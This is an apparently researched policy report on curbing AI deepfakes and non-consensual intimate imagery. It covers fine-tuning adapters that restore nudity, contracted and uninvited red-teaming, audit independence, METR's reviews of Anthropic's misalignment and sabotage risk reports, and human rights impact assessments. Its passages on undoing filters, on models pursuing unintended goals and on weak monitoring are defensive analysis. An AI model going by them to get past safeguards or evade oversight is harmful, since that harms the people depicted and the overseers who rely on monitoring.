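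No comparable study of image generators appears to exist, and there are reasons to expect weaker results. To make a fake nude of a real person, a model must be able to draw both nudity and that person's face. A developer can filter sexual images out of the training data, but a user can still teach the model the face with 20 photographs. Restoring the ability to draw nudity is probably also much easier than restoring a body of scientific knowledge. Hawkins and colleagues thought that filtering sexual images would have limited effect because fine-tuning at home is easy. Users can also keep using an older model, as many did when Stability AI filtered later versions of Stable Diffusion more heavily.

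Sharing makes the problem worse because once one person has fine-tuned a model, others can download the result. Resistance to fine-tuning is usually measured by how much work one attacker has to do, which doesn't account for this. According to Wagner and Cetinic, an adapter called "Nudify XL" had 363,060 downloads on Civitai by January 2025. Even if better filtering had raised the cost of training it to $1,000, that would be less than a third of a cent per download. Filtering would therefore help most if hosting sites also removed the adapters that undo it.

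## What does a third-party audit add, and how independent is it?

A company can count its model's failures honestly and still choose easy prompts or leave out the worst results. A third-party audit is meant to give people who don't trust the company better evidence. But some arrangements called audits let the developer choose the questions and edit the answers.

### Four kinds of outside check

In contracted red-teaming, a developer hires outsiders to attack its model. Black Forest Labs, for example, hired Cinder to test its FLUX.2 image generators and then decided which results to publish. This testing helps a developer find faults while it can still fix them, but it usually doesn't judge whether the product is fit to release.

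Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested the model's ability to do AI research. This capability evaluation did not cover deepfakes. In its summary, METR (2026) says that it worked unpaid and could query the model for ten business days. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

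A review of procedures examines how a company assesses and manages risk. The reviewer might read the company's risk report, check the evidence behind it and find out whether staff followed the company's release rules. The audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms are mostly of this kind.

Some testers work without the developer's invitation, using a product as any customer could and choosing their own prompts. NewsGuard tested Google's Nano Banana Pro this way, as AI Forensics did the undressing tools on Hugging Face.

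| Kind of check | Who sets the scope | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted red-teaming | The developer | The developer | Usually the developer |
| Capability evaluation | Both sides, by negotiation | The developer, a government or the evaluator's donors | Depends on the agreement; the developer may be able to edit |
| Review of procedures | Largely the company, if it writes the report under review; sometimes a law | The company or the reviewer's donors | Depends on the agreement or the law |
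| Uninvited testing | The tester | The tester or its donors | The tester |

The more access testers have, the less independent they tend to be. Uninvited testers can publish whatever they find but have only a customer's access to the model. Testers with inside access have usually signed an agreement to get it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and that the rest generally worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Some system cards didn't name the evaluators.

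### What different levels of access allow

An auditor who can only send queries can prove that a failure is possible but can't rule one out. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. An auditor can use queries to find out whether an image generator lets a stranger turn a consenting volunteer's photograph into a fake nude, but not what the model would produce with its filters off. The auditor also can't be sure that the company treats the test account like any other.

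Internal documents let an auditor check the company's reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument drew on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. If it had relied on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

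A reviewer who sees the full documents can also judge whether the public version leaves out anything important. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). An auditor of an image generator could use the same access to compare a system card with all the tests the company ran, and would notice if the card omitted a category with bad results. But an auditor who sees only documents has to rely largely on trust that they are complete and correct.

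With access to the model's weights and the company's staff, an auditor can test the company's claims directly. The auditor could run the model without its filters, fine-tune it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and check that it is the same model customers use. If the company also shared its training data, the auditor could check it for known CSAM. Staff might say in interviews that the company released a product after a bad test because the launch date was already fixed.

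Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, since a stolen copy of the weights would have no filters. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored computers, much as a buyer's advisers examine confidential files before a merger. Software can also let auditors test a model without seeing its confidential details or revealing their tests to the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

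### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* has nearly 50 contributors from universities, think tanks and testing organisations. It proposes that independent auditors use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate the companies against relevant standards. Since some audits are much more thorough than others, each would state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), showing how much the auditor checked and what they assumed.

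| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off, plus a few documents | Glaring gaps and failures that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
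| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of key systems, many internal records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and relevant staff | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
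| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even by a well-funded company | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems, and that the leading companies soon meet AAL-2. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

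They want auditors to examine whole companies because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A developer might have an audited consumer app with strict filters and a version for business customers that allows photographs of strangers. Or it might relax a filter the week after the audit. They therefore want an audit conclusion to lapse when an important assumption behind it no longer holds, with automated monitoring to catch changes between full reviews.

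Auditors would also choose their own tests and could widen the scope if they found something worrying. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and the final record would include its objections where appropriate. These rules would prevent some of the selective reporting that is possible in developers' own system cards.

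The proposal explicitly covers misuse of AI to create CSAM and NCII, but it leaves out many of the companies whose products can be misused this way. It applies to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and mainly to those with closed weights. ChatGPT's image generator would probably be covered as part of a larger system. A specialised image generator with open weights probably wouldn't be, and neither would a company that builds an undressing app on someone else's model. The authors expect separate checks on particular uses to fill such gaps.

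### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best recent example of what an outside reviewer can and can't confirm concerns misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developer didn't intend, and does not cover synthetic media. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. On behalf of METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

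The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

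That last finding is the clearest benefit of the reviewers' access, because no reader of the public report could have made it. But they relied on a single document, so they couldn't confirm that Anthropic had described its tests accurately or included all the relevant incidents. On the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*, their review would be AAL-1 at most.

The terms also gave Anthropic the right to veto or redact the review. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its feedback led only to minor changes. Their criticism suggests that the veto didn't make them timid. However, the public probably wouldn't hear about a vetoed review, so published reviews can't show how often a veto matters.

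Anthropic has since begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received workspace and company equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

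In November, METR published a deeper assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the company might already have crossed one of its own early warning thresholds. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations of future models rather than what it had observed. METR's review may not have influenced that decision, but it gave investors and the public a second opinion.

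The public couldn't check most of that opinion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

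Audits of image generators would face the same problem, because a report that explained exactly how to get past a filter would also help abusers. If the report leaves out those details, readers have to trust the auditor, so the auditor's independence matters more as it gets deeper access.

### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement?

Brundage and colleagues say lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any shares they own. They also recommend keeping audits separate from consulting and requiring a waiting period for people who move between an audit firm and a developer. No audit firm should depend heavily on one client. Other fields often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but that limit could be hard to meet in an industry with so few leading developers.

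They think payment by the audited company is a serious weakness even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the auditor may still hope to be hired again. They cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as warnings about relying on a few large clients. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. For lower levels, they accept payment by the company for now if the terms are disclosed, but want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

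There is good evidence from pollution auditing that audits can be more accurate when companies don't choose or pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself.

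AI developers could pay into a similar fund, with a regulator choosing the auditors. Measuring smoke from a chimney is much simpler than judging a company's safeguards, but the auditors' incentives are similar.

METR worked on Mythos 5.1 unpaid, so dependence on fees isn't the main concern, but it does depend on Anthropic for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

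Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators sensibly rule out owning shares in the company and depending on it financially or operationally, but they don't cover friendships. METR's publications since Gyges's September article are a better answer to him. They include the statement that Anthropic's case was far from adequate, which an evaluator that existed to flatter the company would be unlikely to write.

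His point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors work for the state and have legal powers, whereas METR works inside Anthropic with the company's permission. Publicity gives METR some leverage, since removing it after a critical report would badly embarrass Anthropic, but a company under enough commercial pressure might accept the embarrassment.

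Working with several companies reduces an evaluator's dependence on any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, carried out with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where METR noted it. Several of the organisations behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, including METR, also do this kind of work and could benefit if audits became compulsory. That doesn't make their proposal wrong, but legislators should also ask other people about the costs.

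### Do outside assessors look at intimate images and impersonation?

Some developers use outside testers, but mostly ones they hire or invite, such as Cinder for FLUX.2 and OpenAI's Red Team Network for Sora 2. None of the cards for these models or for ChatGPT Images 2.5 contains an independent auditor's conclusion that the safeguards against non-consensual intimate imagery or impersonation meet a stated standard.

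The more independent evaluators mainly work on dangers other than synthetic media. METR's contributions to Anthropic's system cards concern AI research, and another of Anthropic's evaluators, SecureBio, specialises in biological risks. This focus is reasonable for Anthropic, whose models mainly write text and code, but less so for companies that sell image and video generators. Companies' safety policies cover deliberate misuse only partly, according to Brundage and colleagues, as do the AI safety laws of California and New York. The EU's code of practice also provides for external evaluators, but a developer that hires one to study cyberattacks may still have nobody outside the company checking its deepfake filters.

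Sora 2 could imitate Bryan Cranston without his consent even after outsiders had tested it, and it is still unclear why. The testers may have missed the weakness, or they may have found it and OpenAI's fix failed. Readers can't tell which from OpenAI's system card, but they might have been able to from an audit report that included the audit's scope and the auditor's reservations.

### Testing without an invitation

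One of the best-known uninvited audits of image generators took place before the 2024 US presidential election. In *Fake Image Factories* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse and disinformation, gave the same 40 prompts to Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Stability AI's DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. Its researchers requested images of scenes such as Joe Biden ill in a hospital bed and boxes of ballots in a dumpster.

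The tools produced convincing, misleading images in 41% of the tests. Midjourney did worst, at 65% (26 of 40 prompts). ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every request for a picture of a candidate but were much weaker at blocking requests for fake evidence of election fraud. This finding was useful because a filter that checks for famous names won't catch a request for a fake picture of a ballot box. A week later, the Associated Press reported that Midjourney had begun to block prompts about Biden and Donald Trump, which would not have stopped fake images of ballots.

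The results are old, and they don't show how often ordinary users made such images or whether any voter believed one. With 40 prompts per tool, small differences between tools also mean little. In a similar NewsGuard test of Nano Banana Pro in late 2025, the tool produced images for all 30 false claims. The two tests used different prompts and tools, so they can't show whether image generators have become better or worse at refusing political fakes. Independent groups could find out by keeping a set of prompts secret and rerunning it on each new model.

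Uninvited testers risk losing their accounts, because most companies' terms forbid attempts to get past their safeguards. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating how readily it reproduced characters from films. Researchers in the US may also worry about laws against computer hacking and against breaking digital locks, even if nobody has yet sued them.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for good-faith researchers who follow rules on privacy and on reporting flaws responsibly. Companies would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). The technical safe harbour is just as important in practice, since a company can end a project by closing an account, without suing.

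An abuser caught making fake nudes could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let independent bodies such as universities decide who qualifies, or at least give people a fair appeal against a ban. Conduct also helps distinguish researchers from abusers. For example, AI Forensics used an AI-generated woman for its undressing test, so no real person appeared in the images. Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours, but want them to depend on following established practices and to ensure that victims can still hold someone liable.

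US copyright officials declined in October 2024 to exempt this kind of research from the law on breaking digital locks. They reasoned that researchers' problems came mostly from the companies' own rules and account bans, which an exemption wouldn't change. That makes the companies' promises more important. But a company can't excuse a tester from criminal law or consent on behalf of the person in a photograph, so its safe harbour wouldn't permit anyone to generate CSAM. Britain's planned defence would cover only authorised testers.

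### Can audits measure more than paperwork?

Audits can turn into checks on whether a company followed its own procedures. A developer could pass by showing that it wrote a policy, held the required meetings and trained its staff, even if its app still produced fake nude images of real people. Financial auditing has had the same problem for decades. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" between the public, who think an audit rules out fraud, and auditors, who promise much less.

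Product-safety testing offers a partial solution. A laboratory certifies a kettle by testing the kettle itself. An auditor could test an image generator in the same way, using secret prompts and volunteers' photographs, then report how often attacks succeeded and how often the product refused harmless requests. Unlike a kettle, a generator's filter may change every week after release. A small monthly test could show whether the original result still holds, and it would be much cheaper than a full audit.

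Procedures still deserve some attention because they affect how the company handles failures that nobody tested for. Auditors can find out whether anyone reads victims' complaints, or whether managers have ever delayed a product because of a bad result. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes are a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. An audit that only confirms that the developer ran its own tests would have much the same flaw.

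Qualified auditors are also scarce. Six people inside Anthropic is a lot by current standards, and many of the experts who could do such work own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large accounting firms work with small specialist firms, and that former employees of developers work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. Increasing the number of auditors quickly is risky, because a rushed accreditation scheme could certify people who can fill in forms but aren't qualified to audit.

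Auditors of image generators may be easier to find than experts on AI misalignment. Cinder's method needed careful labellers, good prompts and clear definitions, and organisations that support abuse victims know a lot about the last two. The price could still exclude small developers. Even the cheapest level in *Frontier AI Auditing* would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which Google could easily afford but which is perhaps a year's budget for a start-up. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, has long charged manufacturers for certification that customers look for, but few people choose a photo app by its safety certificate. A law would probably have to create the demand for audits, and could set a short standard test for smaller companies.

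A lack of standards is a bigger obstacle to AI audits than a shortage of auditors. Financial auditors check a company against detailed accounting rules, and in the US a public body inspects the auditors of listed companies. For AI, an early standard called AEF-1 covers how to run an evaluation, including conflicts of interest and the evaluator's freedom to choose methods. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are still no widely accepted, detailed criteria for the AI systems themselves.

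Auditors can meanwhile use a developer's own promises as the criteria, which at least catches companies that break them. But a company with vague promises would pass easily, and promising more would make failure more likely. An independent auditor could confirm OpenAI's failure rates for ChatGPT Images 2.5, but without an agreed limit on those rates, the auditor couldn't say whether the product should have passed.

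## What does a human rights impact assessment find that testing does not?

A company can use a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) to look into questions that testing can't answer. If a test shows that an image generator fulfils 1% of requests to undress someone, an HRIA can examine what happens to the people pictured, whether they can get the images removed, and whether the product should accept photographs of strangers at all. The assessors start from people's rights and treat test results as one kind of evidence.

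### The UN Guiding Principles

Most HRIAs of companies follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. Under the Principles, governments have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and victims should have access to a remedy. The Principles aren't a treaty, so nobody can sue a company simply for ignoring them.

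Companies that follow the Principles carry out human rights due diligence. They assess how their business affects or could affect people, act on the findings, check whether the action worked, and tell outsiders about it. An HRIA is one way to do the assessment.

Human rights assessors consider every internationally recognised right, from privacy and equality to education and free expression. Testers who work from a developer's list of forbidden content can miss gaps in the list. For example, Google DeepMind's list for Gemini has no separate category for faked pictures of real people. An assessor who went through the rights one at a time would probably notice this gap when considering privacy and reputation.

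The Principles also don't let a company offset harm with benefits. An image editor may help thousands of small businesses make advertisements, but its developer still has to address any harm it does to the people in the pictures.

### Whom should the assessors ask?

Suppose a company wants to add an AI editor to its photo app. Users could upload any photograph, including one of a stranger, and describe the change they want. BSR, a nonprofit consultancy that carries out human rights impact assessments for technology companies, describes the usual steps of an assessment in its guide *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025).

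The assessors first choose a scope narrow enough to produce specific findings. "Image generation" is too broad, but "an editor that accepts photographs of strangers, for release in Britain and India" gives them particular people and laws to consider. They also get the relevant managers to agree to take part, because managers can easily ignore an assessment that none of them asked for. Then they collect evidence, such as red-teaming results, press reports and research on similar products.

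Next they consult the people whose rights are at risk. Most of the people this editor puts at risk are not its users. The woman in the photograph has no account and may not know that the app exists. If the company surveyed its users, it would hear about slow edits and refused requests, and its sample might include the man who wants to digitally undress her. BSR suggests that companies may be able to reach affected people through their existing user research, but here that research would mostly reach people who are not affected.

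The assessors could ask an organisation that supports abuse victims to put them in touch with adults who have had fake nudes made of them. When direct contact isn't possible, the Principles allow assessors to consult others instead, such as independent experts and civil society groups. Assessors need specialist help to interview children. BSR also advises them to look for "hidden groups", people who have reasons not to speak up, including victims of sexual assault. A company that judged the danger by the number of complaints would overlook these people.

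These conversations can reveal things that no set of prompts would. A fake nude might embarrass one woman and expose another to violence from her family. A victim might explain that she couldn't report the image because the complaint form required an account. The assessors then check the list of rights and record each specific impact. In these examples, they would find threats to privacy, to equality (because most targets are women and girls) and perhaps to education, if a pupil stops going to school.

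### Which harm comes first?

A company can rarely fix everything at once, so the assessors rank the impacts by severity and likelihood. Severity depends on how serious the harm is for each victim (scale), how many people it affects (scope), and how far a remedy could restore them to their earlier position (remediability). An impact can be severe on just one of these grounds, according to the UN's interpretive guide to the Principles.

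Suppose people request 100 million edits a year from the invented editor. In 40,000 of those requests, they try to create a nude image of someone who hasn't consented. The filters miss 1% of these attempts, so the editor produces 400 fake nudes. It also produces 6,000 humiliating pictures without nudity, such as one that makes a colleague look drunk at work. The filters wrongly refuse 0.3% of all requests, or 300,000.

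The ratings below use the five-point scales in BSR's guide, where 5 means the most serious harm or one that no remedy can undo.

| Impact | Cases a year | Rank by number | Seriousness for each person | Difficulty of remedy | Rank by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nude of a real person | 400 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Humiliating fake without nudity | 6,000 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmless edit refused | 300,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

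The two rankings are exact opposites and lead to different decisions. If an engineer proposed a looser filter that halved the number of wrongful refusals but missed 2% of undressing attempts instead of 1%, there would be 150,000 fewer wrongful refusals and 400 more fake nudes. A manager who counted cases would approve the change, while one who ranked by severity would reject it and look for another way to reduce refusals.

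Scores alone shouldn't decide which harm ranks first. There are 750 refused edits for every fake nude, so multiplying the number of cases by a seriousness score of 1 to 5 would still put refused edits first. Most people would probably say that a fake nude is far more than 750 times as bad as a refused edit, but on this scale it can count as at most five times as bad. BSR allows numerical scores as an aid but warns that they shouldn't constrain the assessors' judgement.

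Likelihood is also hard to rate, because the result depends on whether it is measured per edit or per year. The guide's sample scale has five bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%. The chance that a particular edit produces a fake nude is 0.0004%, which is in the lowest band, but the chance that the app produces at least one in a year is practically 100%, which is in the highest. For a product with millions of users, the expected number of cases is more informative than either probability.

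### Who owes the victim a remedy?

What a company should do about a harm depends partly on how the company is connected to it. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) explains the three kinds of connection that the Principles recognise. A company causes a harm if its own actions are enough to produce it. It contributes if it enables or encourages someone else to do the harm. It is directly linked if the harm involves its product but the company neither caused nor contributed to it. Companies that cause or contribute to a harm should help to provide a remedy. A company that is only linked should use whatever influence it has over the people responsible, but doesn't owe the victim anything itself.

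An app built to undress people in photos violates their rights even when customers use it as intended, so its developer may well cause the harm. The developer of a general photo editor without safeguards contributes to the harm. If the editor has good safeguards and a user gets around them, its developer is probably only linked to the harm.

This gives companies a reason to invest in safeguards. But if a company's filters are good, the 400 people in the example may have no claim on it, even though they suffer the same harm whether the filters miss 1% of attempts or 50%. Because there is no agreed standard for filters, a company that assesses itself can say its filters were good enough. It might be fairer to require any company that earns money from the editor to help remove the images, however much or little it is to blame.

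The next step is to choose safeguards. The company could stop accepting photographs of other people, but that would also block family pictures and news photographs. When rights conflict like this, BSR recommends asking whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, is necessary, is the least intrusive option, and treats people equally. The company might allow changes to lighting and background in any photograph, but allow changes to bodies and clothing only in pictures of the account holder, whom it could identify with a live selfie. The assessors also need to examine the selfie check, because collecting face scans creates a privacy risk.

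Remedies can include an apology, compensation and a guarantee that the harm won't happen again. For a fake nude, the company could start with a complaint form that doesn't require an account. It could delete the image, use a digital fingerprint to block copies, suspend the user and keep evidence for the police. These steps wouldn't delete a copy that a classmate had already saved.

Finally, the company checks whether its measures work. It could track how quickly it answers complaints and ask victims' organisations whether they still see images from the app. It should repeat the assessment before a major change, such as adding video or entering a new country.

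### BSR's assessment of generative AI

The fullest public example is BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), which covers a whole industry, from companies that supply training data to the people who type prompts. Hoh, Nigam and colleagues (2025) say in *Human Rights Across the Generative AI Value Chain* that they wanted to help people who work on responsible AI and encourage more openness.

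BSR drew on published research, its own unpublished assessments for companies, and interviews with people from industry, universities and civil society. It describes consulting technical experts and digital rights organisations, but doesn't mention talking directly to people depicted in fake intimate images. By BSR's own definition, an assessment without such direct contact is usually called a "human rights assessment", and the word "impact" implies more contact and depth.

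BSR's members include more than 100 large technology companies, among them Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. In its acknowledgements, BSR thanks staff from OpenAI and Google for their input, along with people from civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, but names no funder. BSR sells the kind of assessment it recommends. None of this makes the findings wrong, but companies that might face criticism had more access to the process than victims did.

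The assessment covers synthetic NCII mainly as a violation of privacy, and notes that women and children are more likely to be targets. Its detailed example is an app that puts real children's faces on nude bodies, for which several companies share responsibility. A data supplier has mixed sexual images with pictures of children. The model's developer hasn't tested it against determined attempts to produce CSAM. The app's developer hasn't filtered the prompts, and the company that offers the app has no way for people to report the results. A red-team report on the app might identify the missing filter but would be unlikely to mention the data supplier or the lack of a way to report results.

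BSR doesn't mention in this example that the missing CSAM tests could themselves be illegal.

The recommendations differ by type of company. BSR separates "downstream developers", which build apps on a model, from the "deployers" that offer those apps to people, although one company often does both. These are the recommendations most relevant to synthetic media:

| Type of company | What it should do |
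|---|---|
| Data suppliers | Keep sexual images and pictures of children out of the same dataset, remove personal data, and document what is left |
| Foundation model developers | Set standards for training data and check it before buying; publish model cards; consider a phased release and screening of who gets access |
| Downstream developers | Find out how people might misuse the product; make problems easy to report and tell people what happened to their reports |
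| Deployers | Report problems to the app's developer regularly; train staff to recognise the risks |

BSR's advice on complaints would help many victims, but it suggests putting the reporting tool inside the product if possible. People who don't use the product also need a public web page or a phone number.

Because the assessment covers so many products, it could rate severity only in general terms and mostly left out likelihood. It is therefore useful as a checklist of who might be at fault, but a particular developer can't use it to decide which problem to fix first.

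An assessor can also use the UN human rights office's *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI* (2024) to check for gaps. It lists rights, including privacy, the rights of the child and freedom from physical and psychological harm, and gives examples of how generative AI can threaten each one. BSR worked with the UN office on the taxonomy, so the agreement between the two documents doesn't independently confirm that either list is complete.

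### Can tests measure risks to rights?

In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) tried to bring human rights into model testing. In their framework, an evaluator first picks a real task in which a model could affect people's rights. The evaluator then designs measurements of how serious the harm is, whom it affects and how often it occurs, and interprets the results for each right.

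The researchers tried this on news headlines. During a presidential debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers took articles about the claim from 14 news outlets and asked five language models to write headlines for the articles, using 12 versions of the instructions. They wanted to know whether the headlines threatened the rights to access information and to freedom of thought.

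53.3% of the headlines said outright that the claim was false, 28.2% implied that it was, and 18.5% didn't correct it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the claim uncorrected least often, in 13.8% of its headlines, and Llama 4 Maverick most often, in 24.8%. But 72.8% of Claude's uncorrected headlines mentioned ethnicity, compared with 51.9% of GPT-4o's. An ordinary accuracy test would have found the failures without showing that they affected a particular group.

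The figures don't establish whether Claude or GPT-4o was worse for Haitians. About 10% of Claude's headlines left the claim uncorrected and mentioned ethnicity (13.8% × 72.8%). GPT-4o's failure rate was between Claude's and Llama's, so its equivalent figure could be from about 7% to 13%. The software that labelled the headlines also matched human labels only 79% of the time, so small differences between models may not be real.

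The last stage still depends on judgement. The models exaggerated the political slant of the original headline in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. Raman and colleagues still rated the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high, partly because the models often added references to people's identity, but another assessor could reasonably have rated it "medium".

Raman and colleagues tested text from older models on a single American news story, so the results are not evidence about image generators, though the method could transfer. Testers of the photo editor could measure how explicit the pictures are as well as how many undressing attempts succeed, and check whether the filters fail more often for teenagers or for women with dark skin. Raman and colleagues did not measure remediability because it depends on the organisation that uses the model. This is a large omission for intimate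 images, since a main reason to rank them first is that the harm is hard to undo.

### HUDERIA and the EU's fundamental rights assessment

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has its own assessment method, called HUDERIA. Its committee on AI adopted it in November 2024 to help countries apply the Council's new treaty on AI. The treaty binds countries that ratify it, but HUDERIA is guidance.

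The process has four parts. The assessors first analyse the context to see roughly how risky the system is and whether AI suits the purpose. Next, they plan how to involve the people the system may affect. They then assess each risk by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and finally write a plan to reduce the risks and provide remedies. They repeat the work as the system or its surroundings change.

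HUDERIA covers democracy and the rule of law as well as individual rights, so it is better suited to political deepfakes. A fake recording of a candidate may do little harm to any one voter but still damage an election. BSR acknowledges that ordinary human rights assessments focus on individuals and may not adequately address harm to society.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk AI system. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and how they will handle complaints. They must also notify a regulator of the results.

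Legislators gave this duty to deployers because deployers know the most about the setting and the people in it. A welfare office knows whose claims its software will process, while the company that wrote the software may not. That reasoning works for a system with a defined job but works badly for fake nudes, where the deployer may be the main culprit and the developer decides whether the model accepts such requests.

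Generating images isn't normally a high-risk use under the Act, so neither the developer of an image model nor a company that builds a photo editor on it would usually have to carry out an Article 27 assessment, although the Act gives developers other duties. Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

### Has any developer published one?

No developer appears to have published a full human rights impact assessment of a named generative model. In February 2025, BSR wrote that it and others had carried out many separate assessments of AI for companies, but that none had been "fully published". BSR's main report mentions one partial exception, Microsoft's assessment of its cloud and AI services for businesses. That assessment covers a whole line of business, so it doesn't show what Microsoft found about a particular image generator.

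Google released an executive summary of a 2019 assessment of a non-generative AI tool that recognises celebrities. Companies have also published full assessments of other technology, including Meta's assessment of end-to-end encryption and one of the streaming service Twitch. Both subjects involve child safety and commercial secrets, so those concerns don't seem to rule out publication.

### Are these assessments worth having?

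In *Human rights impact assessments for AI*, a report commissioned by the digital rights group Access Now, Nonnecke and Dawson (2022) warn that developers who rate their own products may play down the risk to avoid oversight. They also warn that without common methods and a proper scope, assessments could become "smokescreens" for abuses. These warnings are mainly about AI impact assessments in general. Nonnecke and Dawson see human rights as part of the solution, because rights are more clearly defined than most companies' AI principles.

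Hiring an outside assessor helps with the first problem, but, as with audits, it helps little if the company sets the scope. A company could commission a study of how its editor treats different skin tones and never ask about strangers' photographs. A regulator or a victims' organisation could prevent this by helping to set the scope. An auditor could also check whether the company did what the assessors recommended, which is easier than verifying the conclusions because an HRIA has no pass mark.

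Consultation can be a formality. A company might interview two friendly charities a week before launch and describe this as engaging with affected communities. Raman and colleagues worry that organisations could use rights-based methods for public relations or merely to satisfy a regulator's checklist. As a safeguard, the company could let the people it consults read the draft assessment and publish their disagreements. It could also pay them, since a small charity may not be able to spend days doing unpaid work for a rich company.

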